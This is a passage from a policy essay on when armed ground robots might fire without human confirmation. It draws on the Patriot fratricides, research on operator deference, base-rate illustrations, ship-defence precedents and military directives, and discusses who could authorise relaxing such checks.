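| | Patriot crew in 2003 | Operator of an armed ground robot |
|---|---|---|
| View of the target | Symbols on a map | Usually live video, sometimes a still image or label |
| Danger to the crew if they wait | A missile may hit them | Usually low, though troops nearby may be at risk |
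| Electronic sign of a friend | IFF, if it works | Often none for soldiers on foot, and none for civilians |
| What happens if nobody acts | In automatic mode, the system fires | In the usual remote-controlled design, the gun stays silent |

The biggest advantage is that the robot's operator is far from danger. A crew shot down the Tornado because they believed they had a minute to save themselves. If a robot's operator waits and the target turns out to be hostile, the army may lose only a machine. This argument is weaker if the robot is protecting infantry, because they may be hit while the operator studies the screen.

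Video also lets the operator check the software's label against the target's appearance, which the Patriot crews couldn't do. But the Patriot's computer misclassified objects by their flight, and classifying objects that way is in some ways easier than telling combatants from civilians.

The F/A-18 case is especially relevant to robots with more than one firing mode. An order meant to prepare the batteries caused them to fire because the person giving it had forgotten, or didn't know, which mode they were in. A soldier accustomed to older models could make the same mistake with a "touch and fire" robot by arming it early as a precaution, which would approve a shot at whatever the software was already tracking.

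Long waits are another problem for robot operators, as they are for Patriot crews. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's investigation, described the crew's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A Ukrainian operator whose robot watches a road for three days has a similar job. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, because they lose track of the situation and need time to catch up when something goes wrong.

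His conclusion applies most strongly to an operator who watches a gun that fires by itself and must step in to stop it. An operator who must approve each shot also starts assessing the situation late, but can catch up before the gun fires. The Patriot losses are therefore a stronger argument against replacing approval with supervision than against relying on approval.

### Is human approval an illusion?

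Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, thinks human approval is mostly for show. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he calls the human-in-the-loop idea "a nonsensical argument" because operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. He says everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the AI and is right, but it ultimately changes nothing when an operator disagrees and is proven right. He expects a country fighting for its survival to use whatever it has, so he doesn't conclude that Ukraine should hold back.

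Human confirmation does prevent a mistake when the operator decides not to shoot a farmer. But Hoskins is probably right about the incentives. A correct refusal often leaves no evidence, because the man walks away and nobody learns who he was, while a mistaken one may lead to dead soldiers and an investigation. An operator who understands this may find it safer to approve the shot.

Other critics share his concern about speed. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI, cites earlier research suggesting that time pressure can make oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice". At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may outpace human checking (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

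The experiments support a weaker claim than Hoskins makes. People deferred to wrong advice often enough to cause serious harm, but the West Point cadets usually resisted it, even with ten seconds or less to identify each aircraft. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a military field study of a robot that gave ethical advice. Participants often doubted the robot's moral judgment, and none mentioned following it blindly. Advice on a moral dilemma is easier to question than a red box around a man with a rifle, so the study shows only that deference isn't automatic.

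The main reply to Hoskins is that people notice things software misses. In the Ukrainian case described earlier, people realised that recognition software had labelled one of their own soldiers as Russian. Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, argues more broadly that software only compares patterns of pixels with its training data and can't judge intent.

Ramos's own experience shows that people can also make serious mistakes. In August 2009, his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were following the patrol and closing in. His snipers, looking through powerful scopes, reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised fire, which hit the wrong place. A gunshot wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

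Trained soldiers could see the target, but this didn't prevent the mistake. The intercepts had led everyone to expect an enemy, so the snipers and gunners may have been confirming that expectation instead of testing it. They were also exhausted. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Even a reliable map of his own men's positions could have done so, and a computer can keep one up to date better than a tired lieutenant can.

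His case therefore supports using software to challenge a person's judgment at least as much as the reverse. It doesn't show that a machine deciding alone would have done better, since the machine might have relied on the same misleading intercepts.

### What makes a check work

The operator needs enough time to look for evidence against the shot. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people changed their answers more often in the harder rounds. Software that finds targets sooner can give the operator more time to look, but an army may use the time saved to fire sooner instead. According to Army Technology, the US Army's ATLAS project aimed to help crews find, identify and engage targets at least three times faster than by hand.

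An *independent view* matters because agreement adds little if everyone relies on the same source. If two people each miss 10% of the software's mistakes and their errors are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. If the second person trusts the first, 10% still will. The Patriot operators with identical displays were close to the second case. A robot's operator would do better with a drone's view as well as the gunsight, and with a chance to judge the picture before the label appears. Judging first wouldn't be enough by itself, since many participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gave their own answer first and still changed it.

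Operators also need *freedom to refuse*. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that a mere veto over a target chosen by a machine isn't meaningful control, and that a person must deliberate about each target before firing. If the robot needs approval to fire, an unsure operator can prevent the shot by doing nothing, but if it fires unless vetoed, the operator must become certain enough to object before time runs out. Even when firing requires approval, commanders can undermine the check by demanding an explanation for every refusal and none for an approval.

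A *manageable workload* means neither too many requests nor too few. An operator with several robots may have to rush, and one who has waited days for an alert may be drowsy when it comes. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting underwater threats in which automatic cues didn't improve alert operators' performance. Tired operators became more confident in their false alarms. Shortening shifts may therefore work better than adding software.

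Most of these conditions depend on people other than the operator, who can do little about a bad camera, a rushed procedure or an order to treat every man in a treeline as an enemy. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define human judgment across the whole engagement instead of focusing on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026) makes a similar point about a House bill introduced in July, which would require human oversight or approval when AI-enabled weapons use lethal force.

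An army can measure whether its operators are really checking by putting wrong labels into realistic exercises without telling them and counting how many they reject. It also has to count how many correctly labelled targets they refuse, since an operator who rejected everything would catch every error. The Defense Science Board recommended something close to this for Patriot crews, proposing that they train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had since added cases like those of 2003 to its training, but that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

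## Under what changed conditions could confirmation be relaxed, and who would decide?

Several arrangements lie between an operator who approves every target and a gun that nobody watches, and an army is unlikely to go straight from one to the other. A reason that justifies a small change may be far too weak to justify a large one.

### From each target to no supervision

| Arrangement | What a person still judges | What can go unchecked |
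|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | Whether this person or object is a lawful target now | Very little, if the operator looks properly |
| Approval of a defined group | Whether the group is a lawful target | Whether each member still belongs to it, or has surrendered |
| Fire unless vetoed | Whether to stop a shot the software has chosen | Any target the operator can't assess in time |
| Fire within a set area and time | Whether everyone likely to be there is a lawful target | Each individual, and anything that changes after the start |
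| Fire without supervision | Whether to switch the robot on, and where to send it | Everything that happens afterwards |

An operator who sees six enemy soldiers enter a small wood could approve each target separately or all six as a group. Separate approval requires the operator to look again at every soldier who reappears. If the operator approves the group, the robot fires at the soldiers as they come out, and the software has to distinguish any seventh person from the original six. According to Just Security, it is also unclear whether a commander who approves an attack on a tank formation is responsible if the tanks scatter and the weapons then attack them one by one, in violation of the law.

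Under "fire unless vetoed", the software picks the target and the operator's silence counts as consent. If the gun waits five seconds and the video is half a second late, an operator who was looking at another screen has very little time to find the target, recognise it and press "stop". In US terms, switching to this mode makes the weapon operator-supervised instead of semi-autonomous.

When a commander authorizes a robot to fire within a set area and time, the human judgment is made before the fight. For example, a commander might judge that only enemy soldiers will enter a stretch of minefield during the next 20 minutes, and let the robot fire at anyone its software flags there. An operator may still be watching, but the robot can fire without the operator's confirmation.

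The table orders these arrangements by how much they leave to software, not by how dangerous they are. Ten minutes of automatic fire into a fenced minefield could easily endanger fewer people than a veto system on a village street.

### When the link fails

If every robot stops firing when it loses its link to the operator, an enemy with a good jammer can advance past a whole line of them, and soldiers who relied on their guns may die. This risk is realistic because jamming already affects ground robots in Ukraine. The National Interest gives possible disruption of the link as a reason for the Jaguar's pre-programmed scenarios, but warns that automatic fire would be a problem near civilians.

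Link loss is a risky trigger for relaxing confirmation because the enemy can cause it. If a robot starts firing by itself whenever it loses contact, the enemy could use a jammer to make it do so when villagers are on the road or when the robot's own infantry are coming back past it. With the link jammed, nobody could order the robot to stop.

Letting a weapon finish an attack that a person has already approved is easier to justify. According to Just Security, early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukrainian operators selected groups of targets at airfields deep inside Russia. Their drones could keep adjusting their flight after losing the signal and detonate by themselves.

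A parked aircraft can't surrender or swap places with a civilian, so approval to fire on it stays valid much longer than approval to fire on a person.

A robot might also need to shoot down drones while its link is jammed. The American exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles covers only operator-supervised weapons, which the Department of Defense defines as weapons an operator can stop from continuing an engagement even when the system fails. A robot that keeps firing while jammed arguably doesn't meet that definition, so the exemption may not apply when the robot most needs to defend itself.

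Link loss is therefore a good reason to buy a fibre-optic cable, add a second radio or keep a crewed machine gun nearby, but not to let a robot choose people to shoot.

### Attacks too fast for a person

A small attack drone flying at 100 km/h covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and 100 metres in less than four. An operator who receives an alert at 300 metres might just have time to look and approve. At 100 metres, the drone will probably arrive before the operator can respond. If several come at once, one operator can't approve every shot even with a longer warning.

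People on foot are much slower. A soldier sprinting at six metres per second takes about 17 seconds to cover 100 metres, which is enough time for an alert operator to look at him. A rifleman who appears at a window can fire within a second or so. A machine gun can't intercept his bullets, so the robot would have to shoot first. To do that, it would have to decide almost instantly that the person was about to attack, when only his head and shoulders were visible.

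The argument for relaxing confirmation is stronger when someone has already fired. The National Interest notes that the Jaguar can carry sensors that pinpoint where incoming shots came from. The software could turn the gun towards the source and show the operator the picture, which would remove most of the delay while still requiring approval. Returning fire automatically would save a few more seconds, but the shooter may have left and a family may be in the next room. If only the robot is under fire, the army can wait for the operator's approval.

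### What ship and vehicle defences show

Armed forces have long accepted automatic fire in weapons that defend against very fast attacks, such as the Phalanx gun on ships and the Trophy system on vehicles. Aegis, which connects a ship's radar to its missiles, can also fire automatically under rules the crew sets beforehand, based on details such as a target's speed, height and direction.

With these systems, people decide when conditions justify automatic fire and what the weapon may fire at, but they don't examine each missile. A captain who expects a missile attack can switch to automatic fire until the danger passes.

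The precedent extends fairly well to a ground robot shooting at drones, because the targets are still fast, uncrewed and recognisable by how they move. An army could permit this and still choose to keep a person involved. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026) describes Army trials at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in which even a counter-drone turret's weapon needed human authorisation.

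Machine-gun bullets that miss a drone can fly for several kilometres before they land. This usually isn't a problem for a ship at sea, but a ground robot that fires at drones automatically needs limits on its direction and angle of fire as well as on its targets, and somebody has to know who is behind those targets.

The precedent applies much less well to people, because software can't tell fighters from civilians by how they move. A missile attack also lasts minutes, while a robot may guard a road for days. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive allowed supervised automatic defence of bases and vehicles "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version limits the same exemption to equipment targets, with much the same effect.

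Automatic defences also make mistakes against simple targets. During a US Navy exercise in 1989, the Phalanx on the USS El Paso hit its target drone, then fired again as the wreckage fell. Some rounds struck the bridge of the USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer. The gun could not recognise that the drone was no longer a threat. A robot that fired at moving people would have the same problem with a wounded soldier.

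### Targets that are drones or vehicles

Limiting automatic fire to equipment removes the hardest judgments only if the equipment has no one inside. If the software mistakes one army's uncrewed robot for another's, the immediate loss is a machine, although people may be nearby, such as a soldier changing its battery.

Software may recognise a crewed vehicle, such as an armoured carrier, far more reliably than it recognises a fighter on foot, but the vehicle may belong to the robot's own side, carry wounded soldiers, or have a crew trying to surrender. These possibilities matter less for a column of tanks firing as it advances than for a lone truck on a road.

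A rule that permits automatic fire at "vehicles" is therefore too loose. A rule that permits it only at "uncrewed aircraft within 500 metres" would be much clearer, and testers could check whether the robot fires only at those targets.

### An area believed free of civilians

Supporters of automatic sentry guns assume that everyone who enters Korea's Demilitarized Zone is an enemy soldier. If so, the software there doesn't need to be good at telling enemy soldiers from other people. It is easy to underestimate how much the setting matters.

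**Illustration.** Suppose recognition software flags 95% of the fighters it sees, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If *p* is the share of people in the area who are fighters, the share of flags that are right is:

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)}$$

In a village where one person in 200 is a fighter, if the software checked 20,000 different people, 100 of them would be fighters. It would flag 95 of the fighters and 199 of the 19,900 others, so only 95 of its 294 flags, or about 32%, would be right. On a front line where half the people are fighters, about 99% of its flags would be right, because it would flag 95 out of every 100 fighters and one out of every 100 others.

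| Share of people who are fighters | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 32% |
| 1 in 20 | 83% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% |

The software is equally good in all three places, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise the same test results for each. But if a commander moved the robot from the front line to the village, the share of its flags that were wrong would rise from about one in 100 to two in three.

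An operator would help a great deal in the village. If the operator rejected nine out of ten wrong flags and accepted 95% of the right ones, about 90 of the 110 approvals (82%) would be right and 20 would be wrong. This assumes the operator really checks each flag. One who mostly trusted the software would do much worse.

The 99% figure, which seems to support automatic fire on the front line, holds only while the people there and their behaviour stay the same. Suppose ten of the 100 fighters surrender. Software that looks for uniforms and weapons would probably flag them about as often as the others, so the 1% error rate wouldn't apply to them. Of its 96 flags, nine or ten would now be surrendering soldiers and one would be a civilian, so only about 89% would be lawful targets.

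Returning civilians cause a different problem. If the fighters leave at night and residents come back at dawn to feed their animals, the share of people there who are fighters might fall from one in two to one in 20, and then to one in 200. The software would keep flagging people as before, and nothing on its screen would show that most of its flags were now wrong. The share can fall this way even if few civilians return, because it also falls when fighters leave.

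A judgment that an area is "free of civilians" therefore goes out of date. Existing law on mines suggests how to keep it true. Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons requires armies that lay many kinds of anti-personnel mine by hand to mark the area, keep it under military watch, and keep civilians out with a fence or similar barrier. An automatic gun should meet at least that standard, since it can hit people well beyond its own position.

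A drone flight that finds no civilians might justify relaxing confirmation for the ten minutes in which infantry cross an open field, if the drone stays overhead. A single flight at noon would not be enough for a gun that fires until the next morning.

### More robots than operators can watch

Armies want many robots per soldier. Oliverio describes an argument by two retired US soldiers, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, that autonomy makes a real difference only when a brigade has enough systems doing enough jobs to change how it fights. A brigade that needs a full-time gunner for every robot will struggle to reach that point. The case for relaxing confirmation is that the need for operators would otherwise limit how many robots a brigade can use.

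**Illustration.** A common rough formula from robotics research gives the largest number of robots that one person can handle:

$$\text{robots per operator} = \frac{\text{time a robot can work alone}}{\text{time each check takes}} + 1$$

If a robot can work alone for 90 seconds between checks and each check takes 30 seconds, one operator can handle four robots, because there is time to check three others while one works alone. If the robots start finding something every 30 seconds, the operator can handle only two.

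The operator can therefore handle the fewest robots during an attack, when confirmation matters most. An army that sized its crews for quiet days would be one operator short for every four robots during an attack, or would have to let operators rush confirmations.

Even four is optimistic, because the formula assumes that no two robots need attention at the same time. If each of four robots needs attention at random for a quarter of the time, two or more would need it together about 26% of the time. Real contacts cluster, since an enemy attack is likely to reach several robots at once. If all four found something in the same second, the last would wait 90 seconds.

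The formula also makes it tempting to shorten the checks. Cutting each check from 30 seconds to 15 raises the number of robots from four to seven, with no better technology. On paper, a human would still approve every shot.

Driving and coordination now limit how many robots a unit can run at least as much as confirmation does. *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* (Lacdan, 2024) reports that an American platoon used two control vehicles to run four robots in July 2024 and learned that it needed a third control vehicle. An Army colonel said that some units had two soldiers for each robot, and that the goal was one soldier for many robots.

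An army with too few operators to confirm every target promptly can automate driving, searching and tracking first, which leaves its soldiers more time for confirmation. It can also send requests to a pool of operators, so that whoever is free takes the next one. A pool needs reliable links, and a soldier who joins halfway through will know less about the situation. If nobody is free, a robot can keep its gun on the target and wait for confirmation, although the army would lose some effectiveness and might lose the robot. A shortage of operators is therefore a persuasive reason to relax confirmation only where waiting would endanger soldiers, and even there a second operator may cost less than better recognition software.

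### An enemy that has dropped the check

An army whose robots need human approval to fire may lose to one whose robots don't, because a gun that fires five seconds sooner can destroy its opponent before the opponent's operator answers. The Congressional Research Service says American policy on autonomous weapons may depend partly on what competitors choose. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the rewrite of the Pentagon's directive, accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". It tells the national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to adopting AI, but doesn't conclude that the United States should disregard oversight too.

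There is some evidence that an enemy already has a weapon that can attack without human confirmation. Just Security reports that in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator. The description comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which has access to captured drones but is also at war with Russia.

It is hard to know whether an opponent has stopped requiring human confirmation, as the dispute over Turkish drones in Libya shows. Each side could also believe that the other had done so first, and an army that wanted to use automatic fire could always find a suspicious video to justify it.

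Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57, such as verifying targets. An enemy's use of unsupervised guns also does not improve the software on one's own weapons.

The argument is persuasive when the targets are enemy machines. If an opponent sends armed robots that fire at once, a robot that automatically shoots back at them may be necessary, and it need not target any person. That would be a reason to let robots fire on enemy robots without confirmation, while an operator still confirms any shot at the soldiers behind them.

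### Proven reliability

If software made fewer wrongful attacks than operators did in the same conditions, requiring human confirmation would lead to avoidable deaths. This is the strongest case for relaxing confirmation, because it concerns the safety of the people confirmation is supposed to protect. Tired soldiers do shoot the wrong people, and an operator can turn a correct decision by the software into a wrong one.

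It is hard to prove that software is reliable enough to fire without human confirmation. Suppose an army wants 95% confidence that its software would wrongly attack fewer than one protected person in 1,000. It would need about 3,000 test cases involving protected people, without a single mistake, because software that wrongly attacked one in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). The cases must be separate, since 3,000 frames of the same farmer would prove very little. If the army wanted the same assurance for night, fog and snow, each condition would need its own 3,000 tests.

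The tests would have to include surrendering and wounded soldiers, armed civilians, and people trying to trick the software. Actors can play these parts, but they can't fully reproduce how a frightened person behaves under fire. The enemy would also change its behaviour once it had seen the gun work. American policy partly allows for this by requiring a new senior review if the expected countermeasures change substantially.

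Software can also repeat an error across a whole fleet. If one operator mistakes a crutch for a rifle, the next may not, but every robot running the same software version may make the same mistake on the same day. An average error rate may not reveal this risk, so an army would need a way to stop the whole fleet quickly after one mistaken shot.

The fair comparison is between software alone and software with a well-supported operator. Comparing the best software with an exhausted soldier who has a frozen screen and six robots to watch would be misleading, because the army could improve the soldier's conditions too.

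Good test results would first justify automatic fire at drones, because mistakes there are easier to define and measure. They might later justify automatic fire at people in a small area for a short time.

### Who could authorise a change?

The decision to relax confirmation is really several decisions, and different people are in a position to make them. The operator knows what is happening on the screen. The commander knows where the infantry are going. Neither is likely to know how often the software fails in snow. A sensible division of authority would look something like this:

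| Who | Should be able to | Should not be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Return the gun to human approval at any moment | Switch on automatic fire alone |
| Local commander | Switch on an approved mode within fixed limits | Add target types or enlarge the area |
| Defence ministry | Approve the mode, its targets and the settings for its use | Leave the limits for units to invent |
| Legal reviewers | Decide whether the mode can be lawful, and on what conditions | Treat that review as permission for a particular attack |

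It should be easier to restore the human check than to remove it. One operator who sees a child should be able to stop automatic fire, but starting it should require at least two people. The second person should have separate information, since having two Patriot operators added little in 2003 because their displays were identical.

American field commanders already need senior approval to use a weapon in ways the exemptions don't cover. Senior officials must also review an approved weapon again if its software, mission, surroundings or types of target change substantially. Approval for a gun to shoot drones over an air base would not let its commander use it against people at the fence.

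The senior officials can change course more easily. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. Human Rights Watch (2023) asked for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Congress has since enacted a section on the notification of waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The section may help lawmakers learn of a waiver, but it doesn't require anyone to tell the public.

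Political leaders can also change restraints through policies that don't mention ground robots. Arms Control Today reports that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied a review of earlier restraints.

Manufacturers would have little say under this approach. The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or secretly change an AI system that American forces depend on. This is reasonable, since a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a battle. But a company's refusal to enable automatic fire would then not be a dependable safeguard. DevDroid, which says it leaves automatic shooting out of its turrets, would be in a weak position to refuse if its main customer insisted on it.

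Soldiers may also have to act before anyone has written a rule for their situation. A 2026 article in The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's software, with 30 of those seconds for the legal adviser. The article suggests that a second authority approve such strikes when the risk to civilians passes a set level, and that units decide beforehand who that authority is and how much delay they will accept. It also suggests that the legal adviser ask the commander, "If you had ten more seconds, what would you ask before authorisation?"

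In many firefights, a robot's operator has far less than ninety seconds to decide whether to fire. These checks would fit better when a commander switches on a mode, because nobody has time to consult a lawyer about each possible target during the fight.

### What to fix beforehand

An order for automatic fire should specify the area, the duration, the type of target and how to return to human approval. American policy limits each engagement to the time and area that the weapon's users intend, but sets no maximum for either.

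For example, an order for a robot that protects a bridge from drones might let its gun fire without approval for each shot from 02:00 to 02:20, but only at uncrewed aircraft within 500 metres, towards the river and above a set angle. An operator would watch throughout and could end the mode early by pressing "stop". It would also end early if a friendly patrol came within a kilometre or the link failed. After 02:20, the gun would need approval for every shot.

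The timer that ends automatic fire should run on the robot itself, because if the robot stopped only on command, a jammer could block the command and keep automatic fire going indefinitely. For the same reason, automatic fire should end by default, and a commander who wants another 20 minutes should have to look at the area and ask again.

The duration should depend on how quickly the situation could change. Twenty minutes may be reasonable for an empty river at night and far too long for a road that refugees are using. The area has to cover everywhere the bullets could go, including the ground behind the target. A limit on ammunition would also cap the harm if every other limit failed.

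Returning to human approval in the middle of an attack is hard because the operator has to work out what the gun has already hit, who is wounded and where everybody has gone. The robot could hold fire while the operator catches up, but the unit must plan for that pause. Soldiers who rarely approve shots may also lose the skill. Arms Control Today reports that the Senate committee's draft defence bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects essential combat skills.

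A software update can change what the gun recognises even if no one changes the order, so automatic fire should stay off after an update until the army has tested the new version. The Cove's article proposes a milder rule for strikes that AI recommends. If the model had recently changed, its recommendation would carry a warning, which would mean extra paperwork and review but wouldn't stop the strike. That may be enough when a commander still approves the target, but it would be too weak for a gun that fires by itself.

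### Has any army published its criteria?

No army appears to have published specific conditions under which a ground robot could fire at people without an operator's approval, though some may have secret ones.

The American directive's exemptions for defence against equipment come closest to setting such conditions. They specify the target, require supervision and, for bases and crewed vehicles, describe the kind of attack that justifies automatic fire. For weapons that target people, the directive gives a review process and a list of things to verify. It makes one senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it contains no numbers, so an acceptable rate of wrongful attacks could be one in 100 or one in 100,000.

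The update the White House ordered in June could fill some of these gaps. But the memorandum calls for a classified annex on sensitive issues, so part of the answer may stay secret even if the Pentagon publishes a new directive.

Other countries have published less detail. The Cove's article finds that Australia's March 2026 policy on military AI sets out principles but no operational standard for commanders. Britain asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", neither of which would help a captain decide whether to let a gun fire automatically for 20 minutes.

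To make such principles usable, the article proposes a chart that combines five phases of targeting, three speeds of decision and three roles for AI. Each of the 45 resulting boxes is meant to hold its own procedure, but the article leaves them all empty for the Australian military to fill.

Armies have a legitimate reason to keep some details secret, because an enemy who knew the exact angle at which a gun stopped firing, or which behaviour it ignored, could exploit that knowledge. But an army could publish who may authorise automatic fire, whether people can ever be targets, and the maximum time automatic fire may stay enabled, without revealing where it plans to use it.
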